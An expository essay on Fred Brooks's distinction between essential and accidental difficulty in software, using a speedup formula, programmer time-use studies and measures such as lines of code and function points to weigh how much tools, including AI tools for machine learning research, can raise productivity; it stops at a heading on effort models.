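# Accidental and essential complexity: what programming tools have done for productivity, and what that suggests for machine learning research

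## What Brooks claimed about essential and accidental difficulty

Essential and accidental complexity are software engineering terms for two sources of difficulty in writing programs. Essential difficulty lies in the concepts a program must embody, whatever tool the programmer uses. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting them to run on a machine. The American computer scientist Frederick P. Brooks Jr. drew the distinction in 1986 to work out how much more productive better tools could make programmers. He concluded that no one tool would make them ten times as productive within ten years.

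In the 1960s Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then the design of their operating system, which was late, took more memory than IBM had planned and cost several times the estimate. In the 1980s he chaired a task force on military software for the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, and the 1986 paper grew out of that work. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1995) credited the idea of sorting difficulties into essence and accident to his wife, Nancy Greenwood Brooks, who had used it in a paper on teaching the violin by the Suzuki method.

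### How a program reaches the machine

A processor runs machine code, in which each number stands for one small operation, such as adding two values or jumping to another place in the program. Assembly language gives those operations short names, usually with one statement for each machine instruction. In a high-level language, such as Fortran or Python, one statement stands for several machine instructions, and a program called a compiler commonly translates the code. A library is a collection of routines that other programs can use.

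A payroll program might multiply hours by an hourly rate. The pay rule is the same in a high-level language and in assembly, but the high-level version takes one line. In assembly, the programmer loads the hours into a register (a small storage slot inside the processor), loads the rate into another, multiplies them, and stores the result in memory.

Many early programmers also had to work by batch processing. They handed in a job, often as a stack of punched cards. Operators ran the jobs in turn, and the output came back hours later, so a missing comma could delay the work by a day.

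### The claim

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) claimed that there was "no single development, in either technology or management technique" that by itself promised a tenfold improvement within a decade in productivity, reliability or simplicity. The title comes from werewolf stories, in which only a silver bullet kills the monster. Brooks thought software projects resemble werewolves because they look harmless at first, then run late and go over budget.

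Brooks limited his claim to what a "single" innovation could do "by itself". He expected the many innovations then under way to reach a tenfold gain together, if people developed and spread them with discipline. The Defense Science Board (1987) task force he chaired took the same view in its report, and added that all of them together would probably not give a hundredfold gain. Critics such as David Harel and Brad Cox found the paper gloomy anyway.

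Tenfold in ten years was a low bar compared with the progress of computer hardware, which was the standard managers had in mind. Brooks put the gain in hardware price-performance at a factor of a million over thirty years, or a hundredfold per decade. The Defense Science Board more cautiously put it at a factor of at least 10,000 over the same period, which is still more than twentyfold per decade. Brooks considered the pace of hardware anomalous and the pace of software normal.

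The paper makes two claims of different strength. It forecasts that no technique would give a tenfold gain by 1996, and it argues, without setting a date, that the nature of software makes it unlikely that there will ever be a silver bullet. Brooks judged the forecast correct. At a panel in 2007, reported in InfoQ's *No Silver Bullet Summary* (2008), he said that no technique had given a tenfold gain by 1996 and doubted that any had since, though if pressed he would guess object-oriented programming. By 1995 he thought his hope for all the innovations together had been too optimistic, and he quoted the consultant Tom DeMarco, who had not seen any organisation improve tenfold from all the techniques combined. This evidence is all testimony, and so is the evidence Brooks asked for in his own test for a silver bullet, which was an independent customer willing to say that a product had made them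 ten times as productive. Even if the forecast was correct, one decade is little evidence for the claim without a date.

### Essence and accident

Brooks defined the essence of a program as a set of interlocking concepts: the data, the relationships among data items, the algorithms, and the calls between functions. The essence is abstract, because the same concepts can be written in Fortran, in assembly or on paper, but it is also exact, because every case needs a definite answer. In a payroll program, the essence includes the rule for paying an employee who joins on the 17th of the month. The accidents include expressing that rule in a programming language, fitting it into limited memory, and waiting for machine time.

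The word "accidental" confused some readers because Brooks used it in Aristotle's sense, which has nothing to do with chance or mishap. In 1995 he explained that he had meant something closer to "incidental". When the Defense Science Board reprinted part of the paper as an appendix, the text mostly used "incidental" or "non-inherent" instead, which might have prevented some of the later confusion.

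Brooks defined accidental difficulty somewhat differently in 1986 and 1995. In 1986, accidents were difficulties that accompany making software today but don't have to. In 1995, the accidental part was the whole process of implementing the concepts. Brooks took care not to belittle that work. He borrowed the view of Dorothy Sayers, the detective novelist and theologian, that all creative work consists of forming an idea, carrying it out in a real medium, and the interaction with people who use the result. Under the later definition, some accidental work presumably always remains, because someone or something has to write the program down.

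Finding and fixing errors is partly essential work and partly accidental. Forgetting that one employee can hold two jobs is a conceptual mistake, while writing code that reads the wrong location in memory is a mistake of representation. Brooks believed that conceptual mistakes did far more damage in most systems, and that specifying, designing and testing the concepts was the hard part of the job. His thesis depends on this, because removing accidental work can raise productivity tenfold only if that work is at least nine-tenths of the total.

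### Why the essence stays hard

Brooks named four properties of software that no tool removes: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Even a routine application such as payroll has all four.

Brooks used "complexity" to mean that a program has few repeated parts and that its parts interact. Parts rarely repeat because a programmer who notices two similar ones turns them into one subroutine. A building ten times as large has many more of the same windows, whereas a payroll program ten times as large has more rules, all different, that affect one another. Overtime, sick leave, a pension deduction and a mid-month pay rise are each simple enough, but handling them all for one employee in the same month is not. Ten such yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations. Brooks blamed this growth for unreliable programs, security holes, and much of the difficulty team members have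 in explaining things to one another. Physicists deal with complexity by using simplified models, but these work only when the omitted details do not matter, and the details of a payroll program determine what people are paid.

Conformity is complexity that comes from outside the program. The payroll program has to produce the tax authority's form and the bank's file format, and no deep principle explains why either looks as it does, because different people designed them at different times. The programmer can't hope to find a simple law underneath, as a physicist can, and can't remove this complexity by redesigning the program alone.

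The tax code also changes, and software has to change with it. Brooks called this changeability. Programs also have to change because users who find them useful start wanting them to do things at the edge of their original purpose, and because successful programs tend to outlive the computers they were written for. Manufacturers mostly change a car by releasing next year's model, but people expect to change software in place, partly because it looks so easy to change.

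Invisibility means that software has no natural picture. An architect can see on a floor plan that a door opens onto a staircase. For the payroll program, one diagram might show the order of the calculations, another the path of an employee's hours from timesheet to payslip, and another which parts depend on the tax tables. Combining these diagrams produces a tangle. Brooks thought the lack of a natural picture made it harder for a person to design software and to discuss the design with others.

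### Where the earlier gains had come from

Brooks then argued that the three advances that had helped programmers most had each removed an accidental difficulty. High-level languages, which most observers credited with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, freed programmers from dealing with registers and branches, which had never been part of the problem they were solving. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, so programmers got results while the work was still fresh in their minds. With batch processing, they forgot the details of what they had been doing, and sometimes the point of it, before the output arrived. Unified programming environments, of which Unix and Interlisp were the first in wide use, provided shared libraries, common file formats and ways to feed one program's output into another.

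Brooks saw a natural ceiling on such gains. At best, a language can supply every construct the programmer already has in mind. Faster response stops helping once the delay is too short to notice, a threshold Brooks put at about a tenth of a second. People building programming environments had probably solved the problems with the biggest benefits first.

The Defense Science Board put the gain from high-level languages at tenfold, from time-sharing at two to five times, and from environments at double or better, but gave no measurements for any of them. If the tenfold figure is right, high-level languages met Brooks's standard for a silver bullet, leaving aside the ten-year limit. This is consistent with his position that accidental work dominated programming in the 1950s but no longer did by 1986, so reducing it further would not bring another tenfold gain.

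### The candidates Brooks doubted

Brooks spends much of the paper considering whether the promising technologies of the time addressed the concepts in software or only their expression. He saw Ada, a language commissioned by the US Department of Defense, as one more high-level language, and thought the biggest gain had come from the first move away from machine-level programming. He expected Ada's main benefit to be that switching to it would force organisations to train programmers in modern design. He had more hope for object-oriented programming, in which programmers bundle data with the operations allowed on it, but thought it too could only remove accidental difficulties from the expression of a design. He expected little from faster workstations, because programmers already spent most of their day thinking. He thought graphical programming was limited by the invisibility of software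 and by the small screens of the time.

Brooks borrowed a distinction between two meanings of "artificial intelligence" from the software engineer David Parnas. The broad meaning was any use of computers on problems that had previously needed human intelligence, and the narrow one was a specific technique, programming with rules of thumb taken from human experts. Brooks could find no technology common to everything the broad meaning covered. He doubted that speech or image recognition would help programmers much, since the hard thing about software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He thought expert systems, which apply stored rules to the facts of a case, looked more useful. They might suggest tests or likely causes of a bug, and they could let beginners benefit from the experience of the best programmers.

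Brooks also considered "automatic programming", meaning the generation of a program from a statement of the problem. It worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and known rules determine the method of solution. He found it hard to imagine how it could spread to ordinary software. This was a judgment about the techniques of 1986, and the general argument behind it applies to tools that help programmers express what they have already decided, but not to systems that make some of the decisions.

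Program verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Brooks objected that it took so much labour that people had verified only a few substantial programs. He also objected that a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and that arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the task. Making proofs easier to produce would answer the first objection but not the second, because a payroll program could still be proved to meet a specification that omits part-time staff.

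### What Brooks recommended instead

If working out the concepts takes most of the time, large gains have to come from reducing that work, and Brooks proposed four ways to do so. The most radical was to buy software instead of writing it. A $100,000 package cost about as much as a programmer for a year, and the buyer could have it at once. Brooks added that having n copies of a package in use multiplies its developers' productivity by n. By that measure, any package with ten customers gives a tenfold gain, so his thesis makes sense only if it is about the labour of writing a given program, not the amount of software people get to use.

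One of Brooks's examples was payroll software. In the 1950s and 1960s firms refused payroll packages because their requirements were too particular, but by the 1980s they were buying them. Brooks thought that the packages had changed little, though he later accepted that he had underrated how far customers could adapt them. The larger change was in the price of computers. A firm that paid $2 million for a machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. A firm with a $50,000 machine could not, so it changed its payroll procedure to fit the package. This is slightly awkward for a theory of essential difficulty, because it shows that firms could change the rules that programmers had laboured to conform to, and did so once a custom program cost five times as much as the computer.

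The other recommendations concern how people arrive at the right concepts. Brooks held that clients cannot know what they want in enough detail until they have tried some version of it. He therefore recommended that developers build a rapid prototype, which performs the main functions and skips the exceptions, and let the client use it. He also urged developers to grow programs instead of building them, as Harlan Mills had proposed. They would start with a program that runs but does nothing useful, because it only calls empty subprograms, and then fill in the subprograms one by one. Brooks reported that teams in his laboratory class could grow far more complex programs in four months than they could build.

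Finally, Brooks argued that organisations should look for great designers and reward them as they reward great managers. He wrote that many studies put the gap between great and average designers at close to tenfold, though he named none of them in the paper. The figure is odd because it is close to the gain he said no tool would provide.

### The same question in machine learning

Machine learning researchers also spend their days getting ideas to run on computers, so one can ask how much of the difficulty in their work is accidental. Machine learning produces programs, called models, whose behaviour comes more from data than from hand-written rules. A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training run adjusts them until the model does well on its examples. A run can take minutes or months. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher, or a tuning program, changes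 between runs. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. In an example from Google's machine learning glossary, reproduced in *Hyperparameter* (2024), a researcher might try a learning rate of 0.01, decide that it is too high, and use 0.003 for the next run.

Researchers test a new method by comparing it with a baseline, an existing or simpler method run under the same conditions. The results depend partly on chance, because training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed, and a different seed gives a somewhat different result. If the new method's advantage disappears with another seed, it was probably luck, so careful researchers repeat their runs with several seeds.

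Machine learning research is a cycle in which somebody has an idea, writes code to try it, runs the experiment and analyses the result, which suggests the next idea. These steps don't divide cleanly into essential ones (the idea and the analysis) and accidental ones (the code and the run). A researcher may choose a baseline while writing code, and that choice determines what the experiment can show. Waiting three days for a training run feels much like waiting for a batch job in 1960. Better tools could remove the time spent queueing for the machine, but some of those three days may be the experiment itself.

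## How much speed can be gained by removing accidental work

Simple arithmetic shows why, as Brooks argued, removing all accidental work gives a tenfold gain only if that work takes up at least nine-tenths of the effort. The same arithmetic gives the gain from ordinary tools, which speed up accidental work without eliminating it.

Brooks wrote the time for a task as a sum: for each component, how often it occurs multiplied by how long it takes each time. A programmer who compiles a program 20 times, at three minutes a time, spends an hour compiling. To get from this sum to a speedup, divide the components into accidental and essential ones. If the whole task takes T hours and the accidental share is a, the accidental work takes aT hours and the essential work takes (1 − a)T. A tool that makes accidental work k times as fast cuts the first figure to aT/k and leaves the second alone. The speedup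 is the old total divided by the new one, and T cancels out:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

As k grows, a/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − a). That limit reaches 10 only when a is 0.9.

| Accidental share a | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Accidental work cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

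A tenfold gain therefore requires accidental work to take up at least nine-tenths of the time, and at exactly that share the tool must remove all of it. A tool that only does the accidental work five times as fast gives a speedup of 3.57. When the share is one half, a fivefold tool gives a speedup of 1.67 and removing the accidental work entirely gives 2, so there is little reason to keep improving the tool.

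The speedup formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers with many processors. The part of a calculation that has to run in sequence limits the speedup, however many processors share the rest. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the law to people working with AI, where the sequential part corresponds to the decisions that the AI system cannot predict from what it already knows. Liang concedes that Amdahl's law is just algebra on a definition. The same is true of the speedup formula, so the algebra is reliable, but people can easily put the wrong values of a or k into it.

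If a tool reduces only accidental work and makes the whole job S times faster, accidental work must have been at least 1 − 1/S of the total beforehand. Most observers credited high-level languages with a fivefold gain, which implies that at least 80% of the earlier work was accidental.

### Several tools in a row

Suppose a program takes 100 hours to write, 90 of them spent on accidental work. A tool that makes accidental work five times as fast cuts the 90 hours to 18, and the total to 28. A second fivefold tool cuts the 18 hours to 3.6, and a third cuts those to 0.72. Each tool speeds up accidental work by the same factor, but the speedups for the whole job are 3.57, 2.06 and 1.27, because the accidental share falls from 90% to 64%, then 26%, then 7%. Together, the three tools make the job 9.3 times as fast, just under the limit of 10 set by the 10 hours of essential work. Brooks used the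 same reasoning when he doubted the gains from Ada, which was one more high-level language.

Speedups multiply like this only if each one is measured with the previous tool already in use. Two fivefold tools tested separately on the original job would each speed it up by a factor of 3.57, and multiplying those results gives 12.8, which is more than the maximum possible speedup for the job.

The opposite mistake is possible when tools remove different accidents. Suppose 50 of the 100 hours go on machine-level detail, 40 on waiting for the computer and 10 on the concepts. Removing the waiting first cuts the job from 100 hours to 60, a speedup of 1.67. Removing it after the machine-level detail has gone cuts the job from 50 hours to 10, a speedup of 5. Each tool still reduces the total accidental share, but any accident not yet removed takes up a larger share of the remaining time. A late tool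 can therefore produce a large gain if it removes an accident that earlier tools missed.

The Defense Science Board's lowest estimates of the productivity gains from high-level languages, time-sharing and programming environments are factors of 10, 2 and 2. If each gain came on top of the last, they multiply to 40. If the tools removed only accidental work, programmers before high-level languages spent at most one hour in forty on conceptual work. That seems too little, so either the estimates are too high or the tools also saved time on conceptual work.

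### Brooks's estimate of the accidental share

In 1986 Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of a programmer's time, but he gave no figure. In 1995 *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, a chapter he added to *The Mythical Man-Month*, put the accidental share of the work at "about half or less". He stressed that this was only an opinion. He thought the truth of his central argument depended on this fraction, which could in principle be measured. He also pointed out that nobody had claimed, in print or in letters to him, that the share was as high as nine-tenths, though his correspondents had presumably not measured it either.

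If Brooks was right, tools that remove only accidental work could at best double productivity from then on. His older rule of thumb for scheduling a project allows a slightly larger gain. It allots a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding and a quarter to each of two stages of testing. Eliminating the coding would make a project 1.2 times as fast. Eliminating all the testing as well would make it 3 times as fast, though some of the mistakes that testing catches are conceptual.

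In the book's *Notes and References*, Brooks cited the closest thing to a measurement he could find, *Software tasks* by Glass, Vessey and Conger (1992). They asked highly experienced raters to sort software tasks into intellectual and clerical (routine) ones, then videotaped and timed novice systems analysts drawing up requirements. Intellectual work outweighed clerical work by 4 to 1 in both the sorting and the timing. Brooks noted that a 1979 study of software maintenance had found a similar split, and that he knew of no attempt to measure the job from start to finish.

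For the job as a whole, a is probably higher than 0.2, the value obtained by treating clerical work as the only accidental work, so the ceiling is probably higher than 1.25. Some accidental work isn't clerical. Keeping track of registers in an assembly program, for example, takes real thought. The 0.2 also comes from the requirements phase, where one would expect the most conceptual work and the least struggle with the machine.

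### How programmers spend their time

Researchers have more often measured how many hours go to coding, reading, debugging and meetings, which is easier to measure. In the same notes, Brooks mentions an unpublished 1964 study that found only 27% of programmers' time was productive.

In *Understanding Software Development Processes, Organizations, and Technologies*, Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994) studied developers of a telephone switching system with more than 10 million lines of code. Thirteen people from four departments kept time diaries over a year. Although most of them were in the coding phase of their projects, they reported only about half their hours as coding. They worked on their assigned project about 40% of the time, counting weekends and holidays. The figure was this low mainly because managers kept moving them to other projects. They spent about a fifth of their working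 time fixing problems in earlier work.

Perry and colleagues also had an observer follow seven developers for five full days each. The developers averaged 75 minutes of unplanned conversation a day. The observer's notes also show how coarse a diary can be. One developer recorded a ten-hour day as a single block of high-level design, while the observer recorded 13 activities, including lunch, and only about five hours related to high-level design.

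Later researchers used software to record developers' work. Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, analysed what developers did inside their development environments and found that they spent more time understanding programs than on anything else. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, extended the approach to 78 professionals and 3,148 working hours, and found that comprehension took about 58% of the time. As Glamorous Toolkit's *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out* points out, moving around the code, which Xia and colleagues counted separately, took another 24%, leaving 18% for editing and everything else.

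Surveys give a different picture, partly because they cover more of the week. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent their last five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%. The developers wanted to spend 20% on coding and 15% on design. Only 484 of the 6,000 people invited completed the survey, and the company was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. An earlier Microsoft survey with 5,971 responses, reported by Meyer, Barr and colleagues in *Today was a Good Day*, also found that developers spend little of their time on development.

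The share of time spent coding depends on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys by the market researcher IDC and the software company Atlassian that each found a share of 16%, and a study that found more than 60% by including related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). A tool that eliminated coding time would speed up work by a factor of 1.12 on the Microsoft figure, 1.19 on the IDC and Atlassian figure, and 2.5 on the broad definition.

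*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) has the most recent figures. Its 21 participants spent 29% of a regular week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. They already used AI, and used it most for coding, testing and debugging. Those three activities took up 53% of the week, so removing them entirely would slightly more than double overall speed.

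### Why a timesheet does not give the accidental share

Each of these activities mixes accidental and essential work. Debugging, as explained earlier, involves both, but timesheets record it as a single activity. Writing code also involves both, because programmers often discover that a rule is incomplete only when they try to code it.

Reading code can involve accidental work, even though the reader is trying to grasp the concepts. In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) found from two surveys and eleven interviews that developers put great effort into recovering knowledge that existed only in their colleagues' memories, either by exploring the code or by interrupting someone. The rule for paying a mid-month joiner is essential, but working it out a second time because nobody wrote it down is accidental work. Xia and colleagues also count looking at console output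 and at breakpoints (places where a programmer has paused a running program to inspect it) as comprehension, though many people would call that debugging.

Meetings and conversations are also hard to classify. A meeting to settle what the client wants is essential work. But on days when Perry's developers were changing existing code, they dealt with roughly twice as many people as usual, mostly to ask permission to change someone else's code. The next most common reasons were to get passwords or release information from a help desk and to book test slots at the laboratory. These difficulties are accidental in Brooks's 1986 sense because they aren't inherent in the software, but a better compiler would not help with any of them.

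The time-use studies are therefore consistent with a very wide range of values for a. If only the narrowest kind of coding is accidental, a is about a tenth. If all the comprehension and navigation that Xia and colleagues recorded is accidental, a is 82%, and the ceiling is 5.6. Brooks's "half or less" is somewhere in the middle. The studies make nine-tenths look unlikely, because nearly all the reading, design and talking would have to be accidental too.

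### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that a tool changes how long the old tasks take and adds no new ones. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) labelled screen recordings of developers working on 74 issues, with and without AI. With AI, the developers spent a smaller proportion of their time coding and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more.

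If such new work takes a fraction c of the original time, the speedup becomes 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k + c). With a at 0.5 and k at 5, the speedup falls from 1.67 to 1.43 when c is 0.1, and there is no speedup when c is 0.4. Liang includes this kind of effort in the model from the start, counting the effort of specifying the work, dividing it up, checking it and correcting it.

The formula also holds frequency fixed, although frequency is one of the two factors in Brooks's sum. Suppose a full set of tests takes an hour and a programmer runs it twice. If a faster machine cuts each run to six minutes and the programmer now runs the tests ten times, total testing time falls only by half, from two hours to one. But the programmer also finds mistakes sooner, while they are easier to fix, and testing time doesn't measure that benefit. Liang mentions a similar qualification to Amdahl's law, known as Gustafson's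 law. People with more computing power often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner, and faster programming may likewise lead to more software.

The essential part may not stay fixed either. According to Brooks, time-sharing saved thinking time as well as waiting time. The ceiling of 1/(1 − a) applies only to tools that leave the concepts to the programmer. An AI system that works out how the payroll rules should treat someone with two jobs is doing essential work, so the accidental share doesn't limit how much time it can save.

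The formula leaves out quality. A tool that cuts the time to write a program from 100 hours to 80 scores 1.25, even if the program then needs 30 more hours of repairs. Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on software projects, told Brooks to focus on quality and let productivity follow. Jones argued that late and expensive projects spend most of their extra time finding and fixing errors, and his data showed that schedule disasters were correlated with a lack of systematic quality control. Bad management could cause both and so explain part of the correlation. Still, rework took up a fifth of the working time in the study by Perry and colleagues. Eliminating it would give a speedup of 1.25, as much as eliminating all the clerical work that Glass and colleagues found. But Barry Boehm, who studied the costs of software, pointed out that productivity falls again when a project pursues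 extreme quality, as IBM did with its software for the space shuttle.

### The forecast in 1995

Nine years into the decade, Brooks collected opinions on how much productivity had risen. Jones believed that structured methods, a disciplined way of designing and organising programs, had made a threefold difference when he compared equivalent programs written ten years apart in COBOL, a business language. Ed Yourdon, another consultant, saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco had seen no tenfold gain.

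David Harel objected that ten years was too short to expect a large improvement. Brooks replied that promoters of new techniques never asked their customers to wait ten years for the benefits, and that a tenfold gain over forty years would hardly be magical. That gain would take growth of about 6% a year, compared with 26% a year for a tenfold gain in ten years. Jones's threefold gain works out to about 12% a year.

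All three opinions are consistent with the forecast, since they all put the gain below tenfold. They are harder to reconcile with what Brooks believed about the accidental share. Take Yourdon's figure, and suppose a job that used to take 100 hours now takes 20. If at most half of those 20 hours are accidental, as Brooks estimated in 1995, the essential work takes between 10 and 20 hours. If the tools didn't change how long the essential work takes, it also took 10 to 20 of the original 100 hours, so the accidental share used to be between 80% and 90%. The same calculation with Jones's figure gives between 67% and 83%. Yet in 1986 Brooks thought that the conceptual work already took most of the time, in which case removing all the accidental work would have less than doubled productivity.

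Jones's case is fairly easy to explain, because structured methods help people organise a design and so may have saved conceptual work. Yourdon's is harder, because Brooks had classed workstations and tools as remedies for accidental difficulty. Yourdon may have been describing unusually successful users, or comparing them with a time well before 1986. The accidental share in 1986 may also have been larger than Brooks thought. Three consultants' impressions are not enough to show which explanation is right, and Brooks complained in the same passage that productivity figures were hard to define, let alone find.

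## How programmer productivity is measured

Productivity is output divided by input. A bakery can divide loaves by hours worked, because one loaf is much like the next. *Understanding Software Productivity* (Scacchi, 1995) points out that such ratios are comparable only if they count the same kinds of output and input. This condition is hard to meet for programs. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so nobody pays a programmer to write the same one again, and every job yields a different product. Some valuable work yields no code, such as discovering that two of a client's pay rules contradict each other.

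Hours are easier to count, but researchers still have to decide which ones to include. Scacchi criticised a classic IBM study by Walston and Felix for dividing lines of code by the time spent on the whole project, without recording how much of that time went on coding. After reviewing a dozen major studies, Scacchi concluded that the choice of measure could decide the result. With one measure, a modest change in technology could appear to improve productivity by 300% in five years while a major change appeared to bring little improvement. A different measure could reverse those findings.

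### Lines of code

Lines of code are the easiest output to count, though people disagree about what a line is. A programmer can write the same loop on one line or spread it over six, and some counts include comments while others don't. According to *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990), Capers Jones listed eleven ways of counting lines. Counting statements instead of physical lines removes the effect of layout.

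Sommerville (2008), in *Cross-language productivity comparisons*, gives the example of a system that takes 5,000 lines in assembly or 1,500 in C, a high-level language. The assembly version takes 28 weeks, or seven four-week months, and the C version takes 20 weeks, or five months. The assembly programmers therefore produce 714 lines a month and the C programmers 300. Measured in lines per month, the C programmers are less than half as productive, although they deliver the same system two months sooner, a speedup of 1.4.

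Sommerville attributes the paradox to counting hours for the whole project when only coding produces lines. Three of the five phases take the same time in either language, 10 weeks in total, and the C programmers spread those weeks over fewer lines. The phases that shrink are evidently coding, from 8 weeks to 4, and testing, from 10 to 6. Sommerville's explanation is only partial, because the C programmers look slower even in the coding weeks alone, writing 375 lines a week to the assembly programmers' 625. Each line of C replaces 3.3 lines of assembly but takes only 1.7 times as long to write, and counting lines doesn't capture that advantage. If programmers wrote the same number of lines a day in every language, as an old rule of thumb has it, lines per day would show no gain from a better language.

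Counting lines of code is also easy to game. A programmer whose manager counts lines can copy a block of code five times instead of writing one subroutine. One who replaces 500 lines with a call to a library has negative output by this measure. A columnist in Communications of the ACM argued that software development is a way of acquiring knowledge, so people need to count the knowledge instead.

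Still, lines of code track effort among similar projects. In 1983, Albrecht and Gaffney compared several measures of size across 24 IBM business applications and found that lines of code correlated with working hours about as well as the others. But line counts become unreliable when the language or the tools change, and testing Brooks's thesis requires comparing productivity across such changes.

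### Function points

Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points in 1979 to measure a program by what it does for its user, regardless of programming language. The method is now an international standard, according to IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis*.

The counter lists the parts of the program that users asked for and can see. There are five types: inputs, outputs, inquiries, files that the program maintains, and files that it reads but another program maintains. The counter rates each part as low, average or high in complexity, depending on how much data it handles. For example, a printed report that shows five data items from two files is average. A small payroll program might be counted as follows, using the standard weights that Wong, Ho and Capretz list in *Calibrating Function Point Backfiring Conversion Ratios Using Neuro-Fuzzy Technique*.

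| Part of the program | Type | Complexity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee records | Internal file | Average | 10 |
| Payment history | Internal file | Low | 7 |
| Tax tables from another program | External file | Low | 5 |
| Enter hours worked | Input | Low | 3 |
| Change an employee's details | Input | Average | 4 |
| Payslip | Output | Average | 5 |
| Tax authority's form | Output | High | 7 |
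| Look up last month's pay | Inquiry | Low | 3 |
| Total | | | 44 |

The counter then adjusts the total for 14 general characteristics, such as transaction rate and ease of installation, rating each from 0 to 5. The adjustment factor is 0.65 plus a hundredth of the sum of the ratings. If the ratings add up to 40, the factor is 1.05 and the payroll program has 46.2 function points. Typical applications have 300 to 700 function points.

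Function points remove Sommerville's paradox. If Sommerville's system came to 35 function points, the assembly programmers would deliver 5 a month and the C programmers 7, which gives the correct ratio of 1.4. But it is an embedded real-time system, and Albrecht's method suits business software better. Difficult computation between input and output adds little to the count. A program that trains a neural network may read one file and write another, and so score almost nothing.

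Critics doubted that two people counting an application's function points would get the same total. Connolley tested this with 29 real applications, having two people at the same firm count each one separately under the same rules. On average, the two counts differed by about 20% of their average. The totals agreed more closely than the counts for each category, partly because people who put an item in different categories still included it in the total. Earlier studies had found more disagreement. When Low and Jeffery gave 22 experienced counters the specifications of two small programs, the standard deviations were 46% and 34% of the average, though the counters may have been following different rules. Connolley warned that this much variation could hide the effect of a new tool, which might be less than 30%.

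Random counting errors tend to cancel out over many projects, but errors caused by incentives don't. Albrecht reported that productivity at IBM, measured in function points, had tripled over five years. Scacchi objected that Albrecht managed the department and had told the supervisors to collect the data, which gave them a reason to report more function points per hour. The projects had also changed languages and methods, and Albrecht had not explained where the weights used in the count came from. Scacchi added that well-structured code contains more function points than badly structured code for the same specification, but this looks mistaken, because the method counts only what users can see.

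Even when the function point counts are agreed, the same projects can give different productivity gains depending on how the gain is calculated. Behrens studied about two dozen projects at insurance companies and found that the average time per function point fell from 18.3 working hours in 1980 to 9.4 in 1981, which would be a speedup of 1.95. Behrens also divided actual hours by estimated hours. That index fell from 1.00 to 0.74, and Behrens concluded that productivity had risen by 26%. But doing the work in 74% of the time is a speedup of 1.35, or a 35% rise in productivity.

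### Converting lines into function points

A function point count took nearly five hours on average in Connolley's study, and for many old projects only the number of lines of code survives. *Backfiring* (Jones, 1995) described a shortcut that divides the number of lines by the average number of lines per function point in the program's language. Wong and colleagues give the example of a Java program with 10,800 lines, which at 36 lines per function point has 300 function points.

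The ratios come from tables. *Programming Languages Table* (Jones, 1996) lists several hundred languages, each with a "level" and a number of statements per function point. The *Function Points Languages Table* from QSM, a consultancy that sells estimation services, gives averages from 2,192 completed projects.

| Language | Level (Jones) | Lines per function point (Jones) | Lines per function point (QSM) |
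|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 1 | 320 | 119 |
| C | 2.5 | 128 | 97 |
| COBOL | 3 | 107 | 61 |
| C++ | 6 | 53 | 50 |
| Perl | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| SQL | 25 | 13 | 21 |
| Excel | 57 | 6 | 209 |

Jones's two columns contain the same information, because a language's level multiplied by its lines per function point always equals 320, apart from rounding. A level of 6 means that the language needs one-sixth as many statements as assembly. Wong and colleagues fitted a curve to the relationship and got lines = 319.4 × level^−0.997, which is almost exactly 320 divided by the level.

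This makes backfiring circular as a way to compare languages. Suppose one team writes 1,000 lines of C in a month and another writes 1,000 lines of C++. With Jones's ratios, the C team has produced 7.8 function points and the C++ team 18.9, so C++ appears to be 2.4 times as productive. But 2.4 is just the ratio of C++'s level, 6, to C's, 2.5, calculated without looking at what either program does.

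The circularity does more harm because Jones measured the levels of only a few languages. His firm counted both statements and function points for Ada, COBOL, Pascal, PL/I and several dialects of BASIC. For C, Fortran, assembly and some others, it compared program sizes with those in COBOL. It guessed the remaining levels, some after inspecting code and others from descriptions alone. Jones acknowledged that the margin of error could be high and estimated that a reliable table would need data from about 5,000 projects.

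QSM's averages show a much smaller advantage for high-level languages. Going from assembly to C++ cuts the code by a factor of 6 in Jones's table and 2.4 in QSM's. But QSM's assembly projects were different programs from its C++ projects, and its figures for assembly range from 25 to 320 lines of code per function point. QSM's highest figures for assembly and for IBM's job control language, 320 and 221, exactly match Jones's ratios, which suggests that some function points in the database may themselves come from backfiring.

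Wong and colleagues tested the published ratios on 287 projects in eight trials, each using a random half of the projects. The average error in predicting the number of lines of code ranged from 92% to 471%.

Jones estimated that coding took about 30% of the effort on most large projects, so doubling the language level would save 15% of the total effort and doubling it again would save another 7.5%. By that reasoning, productivity rises more slowly than language level, and quadrupling the level gives a speedup of 1.29.

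### Effort models
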